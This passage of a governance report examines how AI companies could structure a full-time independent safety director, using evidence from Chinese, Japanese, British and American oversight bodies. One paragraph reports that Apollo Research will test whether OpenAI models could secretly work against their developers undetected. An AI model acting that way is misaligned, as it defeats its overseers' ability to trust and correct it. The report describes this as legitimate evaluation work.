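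None of these studies examined a full-time director with a single source of income. Still, they suggest that such a director should receive a fixed salary similar to what her predecessors were paid, and that the chief executive should have no part in selecting her.

### Shares or cash

Anthropic gives its directors about three quarters of their standard pay in shares, while its trustees get only cash. Shares encourage directors to resist managers who waste money, but they also mean that directors lose their own money when a release is delayed.

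Vas Narasimhan's holding was worth about $18.9 million at the start of trading on 19 November. By the next day's close, at $88.91 a share (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), it had lost $3.8 million on paper, more than eight times his annual pay for serving on the board and chairing a committee. Nothing suggests that this has affected his judgement. But if he thought that delaying a model would lower the share price by even a tenth as much, he would expect the decision to cost him most of a year's board pay.

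A company that insists on paying the director in shares could forbid her to sell them until several years after she leaves. She would then have less reason to favour a quick release, because an accident might ruin the company before she could sell. This works only for harms that would eventually cost shareholders money, and if a model caused damage that nobody could trace to the company, her shares might not fall at all. Cash is the better choice for a director whose main job is safety, and the contract could copy the Trust's ban on shareholding.

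### Length of term and removal

A director who needs yearly renewal has to keep pleasing whoever renews her. Anthropic's trustees have one-year terms, so each trustee's $400,000 depends on colleagues who consult the company about new members. A single term of five or six years would remove that pressure. It would also limit how long she works with the same managers. Britain's corporate governance code treats more than nine years on a board as a possible sign that a director is no longer independent.

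Delaware law limits what a contract can do here. Directors can't remove a colleague, but shareholders usually can, at any time and without giving a reason. The main exception is a company that elects its directors in staggered groups for terms of up to three years, where shareholders generally need a cause, such as serious misconduct. According to KSL, Anthropic plans to adopt three-year staggered terms only once the founders' special voting share is gone. But a company's charter can set a different term for directors elected by holders of one class of shares, so Anthropic could give a longer term to a director chosen by the Trust.

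According to Anthropic's registration statement, the Trust can generally elect and remove its own directors. The seventh director is apparently an exception. Head Topics, an aggregator that rewrites other outlets' news, reports that the Trust nominates this director but cannot appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. Mowshowitz notes that one of the Trust's seats is "trickier" than the others. Since Hastings, Chris Liddell and Narasimhan have the three ordinary seats, the vacant one is probably the seventh.

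The vacancy would suit a full-time director, but the company's president would help decide whether she got it. Once elected, she would have some protection, because the Trust couldn't remove her on its own. She might also hold the deciding vote on a divided board, so the founders would have a strong reason to prefer someone agreeable. The Trust could avoid this by giving her one of its three ordinary seats when a director leaves, and promising in writing to remove her only for stated causes.

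At OpenAI, a full-time director would be most useful if she sat only on the Foundation's board, with a place on the Safety and Security Committee, because she would have no competing duty to the Group. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also run the Group, and the board chooses its own members and can presumably remove them. To protect her, OpenAI could promise to give the attorneys general of California and Delaware written reasons before removing her.

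The contract should not protect a director completely from removal. When Anthropic designed the Trust, it observed that public benefit law lets directors weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public for how they do it. A director whom nobody could dismiss would be even less accountable. The contract should therefore list the grounds for removal, such as a hidden investment, prolonged absence or a leak of confidential plans, and state that disagreement over a release is not one of them.

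### Limits on later jobs

Even with a guaranteed salary and a fixed term, a director still has to think about her next job. According to Anthropic, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined its Trust in January 2026. He left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer. In about seven months, he went from helping to choose the board to working for the managers it oversees. During that time, the Trust appointed Narasimhan to the board. No public evidence shows that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, but a waiting period between the two roles would have made that much less of a concern.

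Such a move can pay far more than a trustee's fee. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, has a salary of $1.25 million, and in February the company granted him 1,862,140 stock units on condition that he stayed, Financial Express reports. At the offer price, those units were worth about $155 million. Cuéllar's pay may be very different, but a trustee who earns $400,000 and hopes for even a small fraction of Rao's award has a strong reason to stay on good terms with management.

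Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and their auditors. The same principle would suit a full-time director. Anthropic or OpenAI could promise not to hire her as an employee or consultant for two years after she leaves the board. The company could also refuse to appoint anyone who had worked for it or a major supplier in the previous two years.

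It is harder to stop a director from joining a competitor. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that prevent people from working in their field, though she would still have to keep the company's secrets. The company could pay her half her salary for a year or two while she looked for another job, which would at least reduce the pressure to line one up before her term ended. Strict limits will still discourage some candidates, especially mid-career researchers. A director close to retirement would mind less, but might know less about current models.

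### Staff and access to information

Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for purposes connected with their duties, but it doesn't guarantee them an engineer's time or private conversations with employees. A full-time director's contract should let her read test results and incident reports without asking a manager first, attend meetings about releases, and interview employees alone. She also needs a budget for her own lawyer and technical advisers that management can't cut during the year.

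These rights should not depend on a helpful contact inside the company. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, and the company put its safety teams under a vice president who also oversees research. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo quoted by PYMNTS that OpenAI was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly." A director who had relied on Heidecke for information would have lost that source just as the time to review each model was shrinking. With a standing right to the results, she would not have had to depend on who ran the teams.

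The director should also avoid becoming a manager. If she helps design a safety test, she will later have to judge her own work, and if she gives orders to engineers, they may not know whether to follow her or their boss. She can ask for another test and vote against a release without one, but the people who build the models should decide how to run the test.

If the full-time director's staff reported only to her, the committee's part-time members would depend on her summaries, as they now depend on management's. She should direct the staff day to day, but they should send their findings to every committee member and be free to tell the other members when they disagree with her.

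## What full-time overseers have achieved elsewhere

As of December 2026, no leading AI company was known to have or to have announced a full-time non-employee director or trustee. Paul Christiano kept his government post when he joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was running a university department when OpenAI appointed him. Anthropic's newest trustee, Christopher Stubbs, is a professor of physics and of astronomy at Harvard, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

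OpenAI has some outsiders working inside the company. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months there, checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The team will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four choices but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors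 have far more time than a part-time director, but they cannot vote on whether to release a model.

The evidence on full-time directors is indirect. It comes from state-owned companies, banks, regulators and parliaments, and much of it concerns full-time service combined with other reforms. The main cases differ in who appoints the overseers and who pays them.

| Overseer | Who appoints | Who pays | Vote on the organisation's decisions? |
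|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time external directors, Chinese state companies | The state's ownership agency | The agency sets the pay | Yes |
| Full-time company auditors, Japan | Shareholders, usually from a list that management proposes | The company | No |
| Chairs of large British banks | The board, subject to shareholders and the regulator | The bank | Yes |
| Members of the US audit regulator | The SEC | Listed companies and brokers, through a compulsory fee | No, but they inspect audit firms and can punish them |
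| Members of the main US accounting standard-setter | Trustees of a private foundation | The foundation, mostly from a compulsory fee on listed companies | No, but they write rules that companies must follow |

### China: directors who work for the owner

China's full-time external directors have the job most like the one proposed for AI companies, because they vote on the boards of operating businesses. The central government owns about a hundred large groups through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). In many of these groups, the same few managers used to make the decisions and carry them out. To change this, SASAC began in 2005 to appoint boards made up mostly of outside directors, starting with the steelmaker Baosteel.

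In 2009 SASAC, China's state-asset regulator, issued trial rules that created full-time external directors. These directors may not hold any other post at the company or take a job elsewhere. SASAC selects them, evaluates them and sets their pay, so the chief executive has little power to reward or punish them. Many are former executives of other state-owned companies. Like the professional directors Gilson and Kraakman proposed, they often sit on several boards, so each company gets only part of their time.

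The effect of full-time status is hard to isolate because SASAC decides which companies get these directors and usually reforms the rest of the board too. There is better evidence on the effect of another part of the design, keeping appointments out of management's hands. Chinese listed companies must disclose when an independent director dissents. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that dissent was more likely once the chair who had appointed the director had left, and in the last 60 days before the director's own departure. These directors were part-time, so the finding doesn't show what full-time service adds, but it suggests that directors often have doubts they don't express while they still owe someone their seat.

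Another study of the same disclosures gives a reason for caution about banning directors from other work. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao found that younger directors, who had more of their careers ahead of them, dissented more often. Dissenters later gained more seats on other boards. A full-time director can't take such seats while she serves. Her dissent could still help her get them after her term if other organisations learn how she voted, but an AI company would normally keep her votes secret.

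The directors SASAC chooses are independent of managers but not of the state. The Communist Party chooses the leaders of the largest groups, and a director who opposed a project the government wanted would be opposing her own employer. The agency also recruits from the companies it supervises. Jiang Jiemin, who took charge of SASAC in March 2013, had chaired the oil company CNPC, one of the worst-run companies on the agency's list. The party announced a corruption investigation into him that September, and in 2015 a court sentenced him to 16 years in prison for taking bribes and other offences.

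China had already tried stricter separation, with supervisors who had no vote. Under regulations of 2000, the State Council, China's cabinet, sent teams of full-time supervisors into the large state companies. The government paid for their work, and they could not accept gifts or payments from the company or serve a second three-year term there. They were forbidden to interfere in business decisions, so they mostly reviewed what managers had already done. The government abolished the teams in 2018 and gave their duties to the National Audit Office. The change was part of a wider reorganisation, so it doesn't prove that the teams had failed, but it shows how easily a government can end an arrangement that depends on it.

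Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could copy the useful part of SASAC's design by choosing a full-time director itself and setting her pay. OpenAI would find this harder, because most of the Foundation's directors also vote on the Group's board.

### Japan: every day at the company, but no vote

Japan has required full-time overseers at many of its large companies since 1981. Shareholders elect company auditors, or *kansayaku*, to monitor the directors, while a separate accounting firm audits the accounts. The Companies Act requires a company with a board of auditors to have at least three, with at least half from outside the company and at least one working full-time. Legislators added the full-time requirement after the corporate scandals of the 1970s so that someone would watch the directors between meetings. The Act does not define "full-time," but lawyers usually take it to mean working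 the company's normal hours without another full-time job.

The auditors have strong protection on paper. They serve four-year terms, compared with one or two years for directors, and shareholders need a two-thirds vote to remove one of them. Managers need the auditors' consent to propose a new auditor. Auditors attend board meetings and must object to unlawful conduct, but they can't vote. They can inspect records, question staff and ask a court to stop a director from breaking the law. They very rarely go to court, but in 2008 an auditor at Kasuga Denki, an electrical equipment maker, obtained an order against the company's president.

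In Japan, a company's full-time auditor is usually one of its former managers, while most outside auditors are part-time. Comparing the two groups therefore means comparing insiders who have plenty of time with outsiders who have little. Companies can avoid the full-time requirement by having a committee of directors do the monitoring instead. But these directors can vote, unlike the auditors, so a company that switches changes both the time requirement and the monitors' powers. This makes it hard to tell from the Japanese system whether an outsider with a full-time post would do better than either group.

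The Olympus case shows what can go wrong when a full-time overseer comes from inside the company. Olympus, which makes cameras and medical equipment, hid investment losses for more than a decade. When it admitted this in November 2011, one of its full-time auditors was Hideo Yamada, a former finance executive. He had the time, access and expertise to uncover the fraud, but he had helped to hide it. He later pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence.

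Toshiba had a similar problem under the committee structure. Independent investigators concluded in 2015 that the company had overstated its profits by about ¥152 billion over roughly seven years. Makoto Kubo, a former finance chief, led the audit committee. According to the investigators, another member repeatedly asked him to examine the computer business's accounts, but the committee did not. The outside members had less time and little expertise in accounting, so they depended on Kubo.

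A full-time director at an AI company would be unlikely to have a crime to hide, but a former head of safety testing who took the seat might have to judge methods she had designed. The company would probably regard her as the most qualified candidate. A two-year waiting period might not remove the conflict if the company still used her tests. Part-time colleagues might also leave the questions to her, as Toshiba's outside directors did with Kubo.

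The Japanese auditor (*kansayaku*) lacks a vote, but this matters less than it seems if he can make a problem public or take it to court. It matters more when the conduct is lawful but dangerous, because he has much weaker grounds for objecting to a lawful release he considers reckless than for challenging an illegal one. Most disputes over releasing an AI model are likely to be about lawful releases that may be dangerous, so a full-time overseer without a vote would depend on persuading directors who had one.

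### British banks: more time for the chair

After several British banks had to be rescued in 2008, the government asked Sir David Walker, a former banker and regulator, to review how banks were run. His final report, in November 2009, recommended that the chair of a large bank spend around two-thirds of his or her working time on it. The chair could do other work, but the bank should come first in an emergency. Walker also wanted some non-executive directors to commit 30 to 36 days a year.

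Walker's reasons mainly concerned effort and expertise. He thought boards had failed to challenge executives on risk, partly because the rules had placed too much weight on independence and too little on knowledge of finance. At Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), for example, the chair, Sir Tom McKillop, was a chemist who had run the drug company AstraZeneca and had no significant tie to a rival bank. In 2007 RBS led the takeover of most of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO after seeing very little of its internal information. The Financial Services Authority's 2011 report on RBS's failure describes the material as two lever arch folders and a CD. The RBS board discussed the deal many times and approved it unanimously.

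Walker became chair of Barclays in 2012 for £750,000 a year. Barclays later told shareholders that it expected its chair to work up to 80% of full time. A chair with that much time can act quickly. John McFarlane took over from Walker in April 2015 and had removed the chief executive, Antony Jenkins, by July. But McFarlane then ran the bank as executive chairman until a replacement arrived in December, so for those months the main overseer of management was also its head. An AI company should decide in advance that its full-time director will not fill in for the chief executive, because she will often be the easiest person to ask.

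Even with more time for the job, the chair still relied on the chief executive for facts. In 2019 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority asked Barclays about the relationship between its chief executive, Jes Staley, and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Nigel Higgins, who had succeeded McFarlane, sent a reply that Staley had approved. The regulator later found that the reply was misleading about how close the two men had been and when they had last been in contact. A tribunal upheld the regulator's ban on Staley in 2025. However many hours Higgins worked at the bank, he would have had to look for evidence that did not come from Staley to learn this.

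The review's effect is hard to measure because the large banks all came under the same pressure at the same time, and regulators also forced them to hold more capital and made senior people personally accountable. If these banks have been safer since, the time their chairs give to the job is probably not the main cause.

Studies from Germany and the United States bear on Walker's claim about expertise, but their results conflict. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, examined nearly 600 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. Banks whose boards had less experience in finance and management lost more in the crisis. By contrast, Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) that American banks with more financial experts among their independent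 directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have understood that shareholders could gain from risk because the government partly protected them from losses.

Both results seem plausible, and the difference matters for AI. Expertise helps a director see a risk, but her response depends on whose interests she is there to protect. A full-time technical expert with a large shareholding might understand how dangerous a model was and still justify releasing it.

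### The American audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has the clearest rule against other work. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. Its five members must serve full-time and may not have another employer or do any other business or professional work. They may not receive money from an audit firm, apart from fixed retirement payments. Exactly two of the five must be accountants by training. Members may serve at most two five-year terms.

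Congress had already seen part-time oversight fail. From 1977 a part-time Public Oversight Board, funded by the accounting profession, had supervised audit firms' reviews of one another's work. In 2000, when the board planned to investigate whether the firms were following independence rules, the profession's association refused to fund the work. The board voted to dissolve itself in early 2002. The new regulator is funded by a compulsory fee, mostly on listed companies, so the audit firms can't cut off its funding.

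Inspections appear to have made audits better. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett compared auditors and companies that the inspection regime reached at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to unexpected profits once a company's auditor had come under inspection, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market between 2001 and 2008, and that they had generally done worse work than the small firms that stayed.

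But Congress also gave the PCAOB's five members hundreds of inspectors, legal powers and secure funding, all of which the old board had lacked. The studies are therefore evidence for the whole package, and don't show how much would be lost if the members had other jobs. At an AI company, a full-time director without staff or access to records would lack most of what seems to have worked.

Board members with no other job have also been passive toward the largest audit firms. In 2019 the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, examined the PCAOB's first 16 years. Inspectors had found 808 seriously defective audits by the American arms of the four largest firms, but the board had brought only 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their staff, with fines totaling $6.5 million. The board could answer that it also pressed firms to fix problems privately, and the law keeps some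 criticisms secret if a firm corrects them within a year.

Some PCAOB staff also hoped to work for the audit firms they regulated. In 2015 Brian Sweet, a PCAOB inspector, joined the audit firm KPMG and took confidential inspection plans with him. Others later passed lists of the audits due for inspection to KPMG, which reviewed those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating on training exams.

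The prospect of a later job doesn't always weaken oversight. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) found that, among 336 SEC lawyers, those who went on to private firms had generally obtained tougher results while at the SEC. The likely reason is that toughness demonstrated their skill. But *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

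The likely explanation is who does the hiring. A law firm wants someone who knows how to win cases and can't easily tell which lawyer went easy on its clients, but a patent applicant knows which examiner approved the application. A director of an AI company is in the examiner's position, because the executives who might hire her have seen how she voted. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was in a similar position as a trustee before Anthropic hired him as an executive.

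The PCAOB's recent history also shows the limits of legal protection. Congress had allowed the SEC to remove members only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), so the SEC can now dismiss members at will. The SEC replaced all five members in 2017 and 2018 and removed the chair in 2021. In July 2025 another chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new leadership. Two months earlier, the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and transferred its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules kept the measure out of the final law.

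In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a former partner at the audit firm EY, as chair, along with three other new members. The board's budget for the year cut the chair's salary, previously about $673,000, by roughly half and the other members' salaries by about two-fifths. There may be good reasons to pay regulators less, but these members had given up all other earned income, and the SEC, which appoints them, could reduce their only remaining pay. A guaranteed salary would limit this dependence.

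### Accounting standard-setters, with and without other jobs

Accounting comes closest to offering a before-and-after comparison. From 1959 to 1973, the Accounting Principles Board set accounting rules for American companies. Its roughly 20 members were unpaid and kept their jobs, many as partners in the large audit firms. Critics said members could hardly vote against their clients. In 1972, a committee under Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, recommended a smaller board whose members would be paid, work full-time and cut ties to their old employers. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) took over the next year with seven such members.

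The full-time board got through more work. The old board issued 31 formal opinions in 14 years, about two a year, while FASB issued 168 statements by 2009, nearly five a year. These counts are a rough measure of effort, because many statements made narrow amendments and FASB had a much larger staff, and they don't measure the quality of the rules.

It is less clear that full-time service changed how members voted. If employers had controlled the part-timers, partners from the big audit firms should have voted together. Howard Rockness and Loren Nikolai (1977) looked for such blocs in *An Assessment of APB Voting Patterns* and did not find consistent evidence of them. This weakens the claim that employers controlled part-time members' votes, but doesn't rule it out, because the firms may have had such different clients that their interests didn't line up. The firms may also have influenced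 which questions came up.

Members' former jobs can also influence them. *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna, 2013) examined the backgrounds of FASB members and SEC commissioners. FASB members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose rules that made accounts more relevant but less reliable, partly because they favoured valuing assets at current prices. These members no longer had an employer in the industry. They may have sincerely believed in a method they knew well, and no conflict rule can or should prevent that.

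The same could happen at an AI company. A researcher who has spent ten years on one way of testing models will probably trust it more than other people do, whether she works for the board two days a month or five days a week. The sensible remedy is to appoint members and staff with different technical backgrounds to the committee.

Both boards gave way to political pressure. In 1962 the part-time board required companies to spread the benefit of a new tax credit over several years. Some large audit firms refused to enforce the rule, the SEC allowed either method, and the board backed down in 1964. In 1993 the full-time board proposed making companies count employees' stock options as an expense. Technology companies objected, and the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging the board to drop the plan. The board settled for disclosure and did not impose the rule until 2004. Members with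 no other employer could return to the question ten years later, but they could not win while Congress opposed them. OpenAI's directors faced comparable pressure from staff and investors after they dismissed Altman in 2023.

FASB's sister organisation, the Governmental Accounting Standards Board, shows that part-timers can take unpopular decisions too. It writes the accounting rules for American states and cities. The same foundation oversees both boards, but on the governmental board only the chair is full-time. Several of its other members have worked in state or local government while serving. In 2012 the board required governments to report their unfunded pension promises on their balance sheets, a change many of them had opposed. The rule made the finances of some members' own employers look worse. One decision is weak evidence, but it suggests that professional norms and a public process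 can restrain a conflict of interest without a ban on other work.

The International Accounting Standards Board deliberately combined full-time and part-time members. When it began in 2001, it had twelve full-time members, who had to leave their employers, and two part-time members. All had an equal vote. The first part-time members were Mary Barth, a professor at Stanford, and Robert Herz, a partner at the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, who could both bring recent experience to the discussion. Part-time members still had to devote most of their working time to the board, far more than the five hours a week OpenAI has reported for its directors.

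Technical knowledge becomes outdated faster in AI than in accounting. When he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that he expects full automation of AI research could bring more progress in algorithms within six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. His forecast is very uncertain, but even much slower progress would soon outdate the knowledge of someone who had stopped doing research. A full-time director would see new models and test results every week, so she would probably keep up with her own company. But she might lose touch with other laboratories, where part-time directors who still do research have colleagues. A safety committee with one full-time member and two or three active researchers would have some knowledge of both the company and other laboratories, although the researchers' jobs would bring back ties that full-time service is meant to remove.

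Serving full-time also gives a director more hours but won't turn a generalist into a technical expert. That limit would apply to the current trustees of Anthropic's Trust if Mowshowitz is right that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

### The same people with and without second jobs

Parliaments allow a more direct comparison, because only some members keep another job. Members also oversee a government that has much more information than they do. In *Moonlighting Politicians* (2010), Stefano Gagliarducci, Tommaso Nannicini and Paolo Naticchioni studied members of the Italian parliament from 1996 to 2006. Those with higher outside incomes missed more votes. In *Outside Earnings, Absence, and Activity* (2014), Felix Arnold, Björn Kauder and Niklas Potrafke found a weaker pattern in Germany. Members with outside earnings were not noticeably more absent or less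 likely to give speeches, though they contributed less in some other ways.

People who keep a second job might be less diligent than others even without it. Simon Weschle (2022) avoided much of this problem in *Politicians' Private Sector Jobs and Parliamentary Behavior* by comparing the same members of the British House of Commons before and after they took private jobs. Members of the governing Conservative Party asked about 60% more written questions while they held such jobs. Many of the extra questions were about the internal plans and projects of government departments, information that a company might find useful.

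By a simple count of activity, these members worked harder when they had an outside employer. If a board measured its directors by meetings attended and questions asked, a director collecting information for her other company could look like its best overseer. Unlike company directors, politicians have voters to please, and a member of parliament can publish answers that a director must keep secret. But the British result makes it risky to treat effort as a sign of loyalty. An AI company should ask what a director's questions were about and whether her other employer would have wanted to know the answers.
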